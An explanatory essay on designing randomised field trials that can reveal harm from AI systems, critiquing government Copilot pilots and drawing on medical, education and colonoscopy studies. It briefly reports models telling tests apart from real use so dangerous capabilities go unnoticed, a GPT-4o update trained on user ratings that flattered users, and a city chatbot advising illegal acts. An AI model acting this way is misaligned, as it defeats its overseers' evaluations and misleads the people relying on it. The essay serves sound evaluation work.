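# How to design real-world trials of AI systems that can reveal failures

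## What is the difference between a pilot and a trial?

A pilot is a limited first use of an AI system in real work, usually to find out whether an organisation can adopt it. A field trial is a planned study in real use that compares what happens with and without the system. Organisations run many pilots and few trials. According to Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which advises UK government departments, AI was so new that few studies had yet measured its effect on outcomes.

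The distinction matters most for harm. A system causes harm when a user or anyone else ends up worse off than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, so a study has to estimate it. Medicine has dealt with this problem since randomised trials gained acceptance in the 1950s, and Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that AI researchers can take most of the methods they need from medicine and economics.

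### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about an AI system comes from benchmarks, pre-release adversarial testing, pilots and field trials. Each is used to answer a different question, and treating one as another causes much confusion.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The score shows how well a model performs those tasks under test conditions. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024), written for the US standards agency NIST, calls this kind of test invaluable during development. It also notes that benchmarks examine a model apart from the people who read its output and act on it, and that a system can do its job very well and still contribute to bad results. A high score can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested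 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The lower figure is the relevant one for an office that puts the same kind of letter through a model hundreds of times a day.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail to learn whether, and how, a determined person can produce a given failure. In the first run of the ARIA programme, NIST (2025) told its red-teamers to get a chatbot to give away the plots of television series, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, and to get a meal planner to suggest ingredients that the user could not eat. One success proves that the failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often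 the failure will happen to people who are not looking for it. A run of unsuccessful attempts may only mean that the testers lacked imagination. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. This weakens both benchmarks and red teaming.

NIST's programme also had a stage called "field testing", which is easy to confuse with a field trial. Testers used the chatbots as an ordinary person might, in set scenarios, and then filled in a questionnaire where they reported, among other things, how likely they were to prepare the meal the chatbot had recommended. The answers record only what testers intended to do. There was also no comparison group that planned meals without a chatbot, because every session used one.

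A pilot puts the system into real work, which can show whether the software connects to the organisation's records, whether staff will use it, and what unforeseen practical obstacles arise. Wilder and Zhou consider pilots essential for this, and note that a small scale and close monitoring also limit the damage if the system fails in an unexpected way. But they write that pilots "do not aim to provide a decisive evaluation of the impact". The team can change the system halfway through and follow up whatever looks interesting, without a fixed list of things to measure. They learn quickly this way, but the data usually cannot support conclusions about the system's effects.

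A field trial shows what changed, for users and for others, because of the system. Its defining feature is a comparison, so a study with 50,000 users and nobody to compare them with is still a pilot. An organisation can build a trial into a pilot by drawing lots for early access, as Frontier Economics suggests. The people who wait then show what would have happened without the system. In health research, "pilot" often means a small rehearsal for a larger trial. It may itself involve randomisation, as in the Irish smoking-cessation study that *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* describes.

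### One fall in errors, several explanations

Suppose an office decides 1,000 grant applications a month. A later check of the March decisions finds mistakes in 50 of them, or 5%. On 1 April the office gives its clerks an AI assistant that drafts decisions, and the same check of the April decisions finds mistakes in 40, or 4%. The manager concludes that the assistant has cut errors by a fifth.

The assistant may have reduced errors. But if applications peak in March, before a yearly deadline, and clerks make more mistakes when hurried, the error rate may drop to 4% every April even without the assistant.

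Or suppose the office gave the assistant only to the half of its clerks who volunteered, and counted only their cases in April. Volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues. If the volunteers had always made mistakes in 4% of their cases and the others in 6%, the office average would have been 5%. Comparing the volunteers' April rate with that average would show a drop from 5% to 4%, even though no clerk's work had changed.

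A third possibility is that the manager introduced a new checklist in the same week, and the checklist alone catches one mistake in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists all of these explanations except the seasonal one in general terms: selection effects, other changes in the organisation and unusually motivated adopters can each produce the same pattern as a useful AI system.

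The same figures could also mean that the assistant did harm. If errors normally drop to 3% in April, a rate of 4% means the assistant added ten wrong decisions to the month's thousand. Wilder and Zhou illustrate this with a hypothetical organisation whose results were already improving before it launched a system. Its average results are better after the launch than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued.

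Randomisation deals with all of these problems. For each application that arrives in April, a computer randomly decides whether the clerk handles it with the assistant on or off, and the applications handled without it form the comparison group. Both groups arrive in the same month, so the end of the rush lowers errors in both. Every clerk handles both kinds of case, so careful clerks also lower errors in both groups, and the checklist applies to every application. If the error rate is 4% in both groups, something other than the assistant caused the fall since March. If it is 4% with the assistant and 3% without, the assistant is increasing errors, though the manager's comparison would have made it look like an improvement.

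Random assignment also balances, on average, the causes that nobody has thought of, which is its main advantage over matching similar cases by hand. Frontier Economics points out that digital systems suit this method well because administrators control who has access and when. They can randomly assign single cases or, where cases are hard to separate, whole teams or sites. But the comparison is reliable only as long as the groups really differ in their use of AI, and a clerk who pastes a comparison case into a public chatbot reduces that difference.

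### Outcomes, luck and power

A trial's outcome is the event or quantity it measures. In the office example, the outcome is a mistake found by the later check. Most trials measure several outcomes, and the primary outcome is the one that determines how large the trial has to be. The choice of outcome limits what the trial can reveal. For example, a count of mistakes gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrongly refused grant.

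Even with a good outcome measure and fair randomisation, chance can affect the result, because one group may receive more of the difficult applications. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, the range of true effects compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level. Suppose the office randomises 2,000 applications and finds 40 mistakes among 1,000 with the assistant and 50 among 1,000 without. The interval runs from a fall of about 2.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from more than halving errors to making them about a sixth more common. With 10,000 applications in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 0.4, and the office could be fairly confident of a benefit.

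Power, which researchers should calculate before the trial begins, is the probability that the trial will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. If the assistant raises the error rate from 5% to 6%, a trial with 1,000 applications in each group has about one chance in six of detecting the rise. Five times out of six it would end with "no significant difference", which many readers take as reassurance. With 10,000 applications in each group, the chance of detection is nearly nine in ten, but detecting rarer harms requires far larger groups.

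Any study of an AI system, whether it is called a pilot or a trial, can be judged by whether it would have shown serious harm if the system were causing it. The manager's comparison of March with April would not have, because it doesn't show what April would have looked like without the system. The trial with 2,000 applications probably would not have either, unless the harm was large. When a study would not have shown serious harm, finding none is not evidence that the system is safe.

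### Ideal conditions and ordinary use

A trial can have a comparison group and plenty of cases and still fail this test if it takes place among people and tasks where harm is unlikely. *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* recounts how two French researchers, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, described the underlying choice in 1967 as one between an explanatory approach, "aimed at understanding", and a pragmatic one, "aimed at decision". An explanatory trial shows whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, while a pragmatic trial shows whether it works in ordinary use.

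Their example was a drug that might make tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy, and that patients had to take for 30 days beforehand. A pragmatic trial compares the drug followed by radiotherapy with immediate radiotherapy, since those are the doctor's real options. An explanatory trial delays radiotherapy by 30 days in both groups, so that only the drug differs. A trial needs three groups to make both comparisons. The same problem arises when an AI system comes with extra human review. If a supervisor rereads every decision that an AI assistant drafts, an explanatory trial would also give the comparison cases a second reading, to isolate the assistant's effect. A pragmatic trial would compare the assistant and supervisor together with the office's normal work.

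Most trials lie somewhere between the two. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, give designers a way to see where. The designers score nine features of the trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), and then check whether the scores fit the purpose. In a British trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that family doctors usually diagnose themselves, a senior hospital specialist had to confirm each patient's eligibility. Loudon and colleagues suggest a 2 for that feature. Applied to the invented office, the extremes might look like this:

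| Feature | Near 1: ideal conditions | Near 5: ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Complete, typed applications only | Every application the assistant would handle after adoption |
| Recruitment | A special campaign to find willing clerks | No effort beyond a normal introduction |
| Setting | One well-equipped head office | Ordinary branch offices |
| Organisation | The supplier's engineers on hand | The support the office will normally have |
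| Flexibility in delivery | A fixed script for using the assistant | Use as each clerk sees fit |
| Flexibility in adherence | Reminders to clerks who ignore it | No extra pressure |
| Follow-up | Extra checks and interviews | The records the office keeps anyway |
| Primary outcome | Similarity of the draft to a model answer | Wrong decisions that reach applicants |
| Primary analysis | Only cases where clerks followed the script | All cases in the draw |

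Explanatory trials can be useful for detecting harm. If an assistant causes harm even with tidy applications and an engineer in the room, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a branch office. But a good result under those conditions is weak evidence that the assistant will work with hurried clerks and incomplete forms. Loudon and colleagues repeat Schwartz and Lellouch's complaint that researchers who want to inform a practical decision often end up by default with a more explanatory design than they intended.

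A score of 5 in every row is not the ideal either, at least where harm is the concern. PRECIS-2 covers only how well results apply elsewhere, so designers need other tools to judge whether the comparison is sound. The pragmatic choice for follow-up can also make harm harder to find, because an office that relies on its usual records will miss whatever those records leave out. As a compromise, the LIPID trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug randomised 9,000 patients but took more detailed measurements of the neck arteries in only 400 of them. The office could similarly run the trial on all its applications under ordinary conditions and have an experienced reviewer rework a few hundred of them, chosen at random from both groups.

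## Why can many AI pilots not detect harm?

From the end of September to the end of December 2024, 20,000 UK government employees had a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The experiment had no comparison group, which makes it a very large pilot, although a government statement on the UK Parliament website (2025) said that it had "a robust methodology". It also had several other faults that would have hidden harm, most of which appear in other government pilots.

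### A scale with no room for losses

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the three months. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

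The survey did not let users report that Copilot had slowed them down. Suppose that half of the users save 40 minutes a day and the other half lose 30 minutes correcting bad drafts. The true average saving is 5 minutes. In this survey, the second half would have to choose the lowest option, which counts as zero or slightly more, so the measured average would be 20 minutes or more. The survey would overstate the average saving at least fourfold, and its data would not show that half of the users were worse off.

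Even with a better scale, users would have to guess how long their work would have taken without the assistant. People can get this badly wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

One of the participating departments asked a better question. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), licence holders kept a diary for a week. For each task they wrote down how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without, so a task could show a loss. The evaluators then made two adjustments. If nobody used what Copilot produced, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot, the time spent on it counted as a loss. This changed some of the results a great deal:

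| Task | Mean hours saved, as reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

These are still people's own estimates. As a check, the department watched 11 staff do made-up office tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. In Excel, the three people with Copilot took about 25 minutes and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the three without it took about 20 minutes and scored 2.7. Copilot users made slides faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while those without it scored 5. Copilot users did much better at summarising reports, where they were faster and more accurate.

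Groups of two or three people prove very little, and the department warns that differences in skill could explain the results. But these sessions were the only part of the pilot in which someone checked the work instead of asking the worker about it, and for data analysis their results were the opposite of the diaries'. Oddly, the department's conclusion cites the sessions as a sign that bias in the self-reports was small.

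### Outcomes that record only benefit

The cross-government pilot defined value as improvements in efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction. It found that 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot, but users can be happy with a tool that causes harm. For example, in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, although users had liked it in tests.

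Time savings alone also don't show whether an AI tool improved people's work. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people used the time they saved. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. The department said it had collected little data on productivity gains because they were not a key aim of the evaluation. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether the department got more work done, the same amount, or the same amount with more mistakes.

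The department did ask about mistakes. In the diaries, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, 43% said they had not, and most of the others were unsure or did not answer. The 22% is useful as a warning but covers only the errors that people noticed. Someone who missed a false figure and sent it to a minister would have answered "no". To find such errors, a reviewer would have had to check a sample of finished documents against their sources.

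### Who volunteers, and who answers

About 70% of the Department for Business and Trade's 1,000 licences went to volunteers. The department gave the rest to staff picked at random within each grade and directorate, to make the group more representative. However, 82% of the 300 usable diaries came from volunteers. Roughly 35% of the volunteers provided a usable diary, compared with 18% of the randomly picked staff.

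The department compared the two groups' satisfaction, found no significant difference, and decided that it didn't need to weight the answers. But the comparison included only about 54 of the roughly 300 people in the random group. If the rest didn't respond because they found Copilot useless or annoying, the comparison could not have shown it.

The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), which covers 218 volunteers over 14 weeks, provides some evidence of this kind of silence. The trial's coordinators and participants told the evaluators that people who had a bad experience tended to stop engaging with the trial, and possibly with its surveys. The evaluators concluded that their results were probably too positive.

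The Australian Treasury's Copilot pilot found more disappointment than the British pilots did, partly because it surveyed participants before the start as well as at the end. Among the 100 participants whose answers could be matched, nobody had a negative view of using Copilot at the Treasury beforehand, and 21% had one afterwards. A survey at the end alone could not have shown this change. But the Treasury had no robust comparison group either, and its pilot began a week after the national budget, so stress and workload might have changed during the pilot anyway.

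### A comparison group that arrives late

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published by the Department for Work and Pensions in January 2026, did have a comparison group. The department surveyed its 3,549 licence holders, of whom 1,716 answered, and 9,300 similar colleagues without licences, of whom 2,535 answered. It fixed its analysis plan before collecting the data. The main result is a saving of 19 minutes a day.

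The department's 19 minutes and the cross-government figure of 26 minutes measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that a better design corrected the estimate downwards. The department estimated the time saved on each of eight routine tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155. The 19 minutes therefore seem to be the saving on a typical task, whereas the cross-government 26 minutes are users' own estimates of the saving over a whole day.

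The 19-minute estimate also depends heavily on adjusting for interest in AI. Licences had gone to people who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them, and who were much keener on AI than the comparison group. Without any adjustment, the estimated saving was 10 minutes (confidence interval 7 to 12). Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar characteristics barely changed it, but adding interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes (17 to 22).

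The department's explanation is that enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks to begin with, which would hide part of the saving. This is possible, but the survey asked people in February and March 2025 how interested they had been before they got Copilot, and the department acknowledges that using it may have affected their memory. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, although they come from the same survey answers. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who ends up in the data, but it doesn't show which adjustment is right. Allocating licences at random would have largely avoided the question of how to adjust.

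Still, this design could have detected some kinds of harm. If Copilot had made the work more frustrating, users' job satisfaction could have been lower than their colleagues'. Instead, it was about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But the study could not detect harm to anyone outside the two groups.

### People who never see the tool

Before piloting Copilot, the Department for Work and Pensions wrote down the benefits it expected and the risks, which included poor decisions if staff did not check the output well enough. The eleven statistical tests in its plan covered time, job satisfaction and how people rated the quality of their own work, but not the quality of decisions. The pilot also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, whose mistakes would affect the public most directly. This was a sensible precaution, but it means we can learn little from the results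 about what would happen if those staff got the tool.

In the cross-government pilot, a human resources employee worried about the reputational risk of errors in grievance cases and performance reviews. An error in a grievance case would also harm the colleague who brought the grievance, but that colleague would have received a survey only if they held a licence.

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a clear case of a pilot that left the search for harm to others. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, journalists at the news site The Markup tested it and found that it advised people to break the law. For example, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and in January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani,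 said he would shut it down.

An employer who gets a clear, welcome, but wrong answer about tips may well be satisfied, and the waiter who loses money has never heard of the chatbot. A user satisfaction survey would therefore count this failure as a success. As with any red-teaming, the journalists' findings do not show how often real business owners received such advice or acted on it. The city could have found the same wrong answers, and learned how common they were, by having a lawyer check a random sample of the chatbot's conversations.

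### Too little time, and no way to fail

Fourteen weeks is a short time to judge an office tool. A Microsoft representative told the Australian Treasury that people may need up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot well. The British pilot gave users even less time, because some departments did not hand out all their licences until the end of the first month and Christmas disrupted the third.

A short pilot can end before slower harms appear, though it can also make a tool look worse than it is because people are still learning to use it. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade feared that relying on AI would weaken their own skills, and three months is hardly long enough to tell whether it does. Formal complaints and appeals can also take months, so a wrong decision in the last weeks of a pilot may come to light only after the evaluators have written their report.

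The last fault is in how organisations use the results. The Government Digital Service asked whether AI tools improve quality, save time and make users more satisfied, but did not name any result that would have led departments to give the licences back. Its report lists several weaknesses of the experiment but states that they did not change the positive findings. The Australian Treasury rated Copilot's progress towards eight intended outcomes, with ratings from "good progress" to "no evidence of progress". None of these ratings could describe an outcome that had got worse.

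The Treasury also calculated that a mid-level employee would have to shift only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. Almost any favourable survey would show a gain that large. The calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes, and a single serious error in a budget paper could outweigh many weeks of saved time.

### The same tool, judged in three ways

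A study in Colorado shows how much the assessment of an AI tool can depend on the trial's design. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and the state agency that decides unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator has to send them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics for these questions and drafts them.

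The trial used 200 past claims, all from people who had quit their jobs. Eight adjudicators worked through about ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with one or the other at random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two of whom had the tool. This produced 788 sets of questions. Six reviewers, mostly from the agency's quality team, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

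If the agency had only asked the adjudicators for their opinion, it would have learned that all eight called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. Many organisations would buy the tool on this evidence alone.

Or suppose the agency had compared the tool with its own past work. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had actually sent, and in 31% they preferred the agency's questions. With only 90 comparisons, luck could explain some of the gap, but the drafts look like a clear improvement.

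In the randomised comparison, however, adjudicators with the tool were on average only four seconds faster, a difference well within the range of chance, and reviewers did not clearly prefer their drafts to those of adjudicators working alone. Reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the study to the agency's past questions in 56% of comparisons, and preferred the past questions in 26%. The conditions of the study could explain this, since the participants had no backlog, knew that someone would check their work, and may have been more skilled than average. In a before-and-after study, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the AI, although people also achieved it without the tool.

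Magesh and colleagues found a possible benefit for weaker adjudicators. Two participants said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with its help. This could matter a lot for an agency that has to train many new staff in a recession. But the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers singled out based on an answer they gave after using the tool, so it is better to treat the benefit as an idea to test in the next study.

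The study also could not show how the tool would affect claimants. Because the claims were old, no claimant received the adjudicators' questions, and nobody could lose a benefit or win an appeal because of them. Adjudicators with the tool asked slightly more questions per claim, 4.3 instead of 3.8. In real use, the extra questions might uncover an important fact or lead a tired claimant to give up. The study lists appeal rates and the time to a decision among the outcomes that future work should measure.

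### When feasibility is enough

One defence of these pilots is that they were only meant to test feasibility, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not detecting harm.

This defence fits the Australian Treasury's trial quite well. Its evaluators learned that a routine software update had cut off some users, that security settings limited what Copilot could do, and that staff wanted training specific to their jobs. An organisation needs to know these things before it can run a useful trial. The evaluators also wrote that 14 weeks was "only long enough for an initial pilot". They recommended that any wider use begin with a small group, and suggested that the Treasury could test the effects experimentally once the product had matured.

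The defence no longer holds when people use a pilot's numbers as estimates of the tool's effect. The Government Digital Service warned that the time savings were self-reported, but it also converted the 26 minutes into 13 working days a year. The statement to UK Parliament said the findings "show AI tools are liberating civil servants". By then people were using the pilot as evidence of benefit, so it is fair to ask whether it could equally have shown harm.

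An organisation should look for harm during a pilot even if it only wants to see whether the software works. Staff in the pilot send real emails and write real briefings, so a mistake can hurt someone. Checking a random sample of this work costs far less than a full trial.

Sometimes a randomised trial would have cost little more than the pilot. The Department for Business and Trade had already picked about 300 people at random to receive a Copilot licence, so the colleagues in the draw who were not picked would have made a fair comparison group. The department would have needed to follow everyone in the draw, whether or not they used Copilot, and judge them by samples of their work instead of diaries that most of them never returned.

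## What should a trial measure if harm is to show?

A fair comparison group is of little use if the trial measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. An A/B test gives some users, normally picked at random, a new version of a product and compares them with users of the old version, so it has the structure of a field trial. Users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. Within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have.

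### Measuring approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release. The company ran benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly dealt with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff tried the model in conversation. The A/B test recorded users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the chatbot.

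None of these checks was designed to measure how often the model endorsed a false belief or a reckless plan. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no release test for it and had not told its hands-on testers to look for it. User ratings could not make up for this, because someone who asks whether to send a furious email to their boss, and is told they have every right to, may well click thumbs-up.

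The ratings were also a weak check because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update, which rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users rate highly. A model trained this way is likely to get good ratings in a test whether or not its answers have become more useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls the result of a sound comparison on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question".

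Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. The programmer Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called this the biggest miss. An impression is weak evidence on its own, but a trial team can use it to decide what to measure next. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while reviewers read a random sample of conversations with both versions, without knowing which was which, and counted the answers that flattered or misled the user.

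OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals, and the next day OpenAI began to restore the old version. It said it would make two changes, both of which address the missing outcome: adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and letting problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B results look good.

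Two other changes are less convincing ways to find harm. OpenAI planned an optional early test phase, but the volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot whose advice is ruining their marriage.

### Harm that appears when the system is gone

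People can also lose something without anyone noticing while the system makes up for it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of harm in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. They assigned about 50 classes, with nearly 1,000 students, to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

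The conditions differed only during practice. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Its instructions included the correct solutions and common student mistakes. Independent graders marked the work. The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI conditions are the no-AI average plus the estimated effect.

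| Condition | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Tutor with safeguards | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

If the trial had ended with the practice problems, both kinds of AI would have looked very successful. But the exam showed that students with the ordinary chatbot had learned less than students with no AI. The standard error in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, implies a loss of between about 3% and 30%. For the tutor, the range runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so the safeguards seem to have removed most of the harm, but perhaps not all.

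A questionnaire would not have revealed the loss, because students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Students who used the tutor believed it had improved their exam results, although it had not.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students had learned from that session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that this experiment and similar ones do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

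### Do experienced doctors lose a skill?

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for them in a camera examination called a colonoscopy and remove the ones they find. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics then switched the system on or off according to the date, as part of a randomised trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the clinics' records to study how doctors performed when the AI was off.

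In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it.

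However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the AI was not the only change. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who are busier, or who see different patients, may find fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for factors they had no data on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that these include withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study, and treats it as an early signal.

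If the loss of skill is real, it also distorts trials of the AI. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without. A trial that compared only these two figures would show a gain of about three percentage points from the AI. Both figures are below the 28.4% found before the AI was introduced, although the drop to 25.3% could be due to chance. When the same people work with the system on some days and without it on others, their results without it may not show how well they would have done if they had never used it.

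The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then after it was permanently removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group showed a clear change between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the AI.

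This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to small ones. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could hide a loss.

### Planning a period without the system

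Both colonoscopy studies lack a group of doctors who never had the AI. A stronger trial would first test all the doctors without AI, then randomly give half of them the AI for several months, and finally have everyone work without it for a few weeks. Both groups would go through the same changes in patients and workload and gain the same amount of practice, so if the doctors who had used the AI then did worse, the AI would be the likely cause. Where a missed finding could hurt a patient, the doctors could do the final test on recorded examinations, or a colleague could check their work.

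A period without AI can also reveal a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. That group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and was still 5.1 points ahead a week later. The group's essays were hardly better while they had AI, but the second essays they wrote without it were clearer and more relevant.

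The harder decision is how long to wait before testing. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, while their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The full loss on high school and college entrance exams appeared only after about two years. The students chose whether and when to start using AI, so some may have started because they were already losing interest in school, which could make the estimates too high. But if the timing is roughly right, a one-term trial would miss much of the harm.

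### Building a harm outcome

Before it decides what to record, a trial team should list the ways the system could hurt someone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends listing plausible failures. For the invented office that decides grant applications with an AI assistant, the list might include wrongly refused grants, payments to people who don't qualify, leaks of personal details, long delays, and clerks who can no longer decide a case alone. Each entry needs a definition that two people would apply the same way, and the list needs a category for serious events that nobody foresaw. The team should publish the list before seeing any data.

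They then have to look equally hard for these events in both groups. If the assistant's software flags suspicious decisions for a second look and nobody rechecks the comparison cases, the assistant's group will seem to have more errors simply because people looked harder for them there.

Leaving people out of the analysis can create the same kind of imbalance, as it did in the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). One group worked on 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and a comparison group worked on them alone. Both groups then did three more problems without AI. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and a simple attention check removed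 3% of the AI group and 26% of the comparison group, and the people removed from the comparison group seem to have been mostly its weakest members. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the comparison group solved 74%.

Liu and colleagues noticed the flaw and ran a second experiment with new participants, excluding people based on a short test given before anyone had AI. The two groups now lost similar shares of participants, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The second experiment also differed in other ways, so the exclusions may not explain the whole change. The harm was still there, but the smaller estimate is more trustworthy.

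Reviewers who judge possible harms should not know which group a case comes from, a practice researchers call blinded adjudication. In the office, someone would remove every trace of the assistant from the files, and two experienced officials would separately decide whether the decision was wrong and how serious its consequences were. A third would settle disagreements. The style of a letter may still reveal that the assistant was used, so the reviewers should also guess the group for each case. If they guess right much more often than half the time, the blinding has failed.

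A trial should determine the AI's effect by comparing mistakes between the groups, without asking reviewers to decide whether the AI caused each one. The AI can't have caused any mistake in the comparison group, so a count of "harms caused by AI" would always be zero there and could never show that the AI prevents mistakes.

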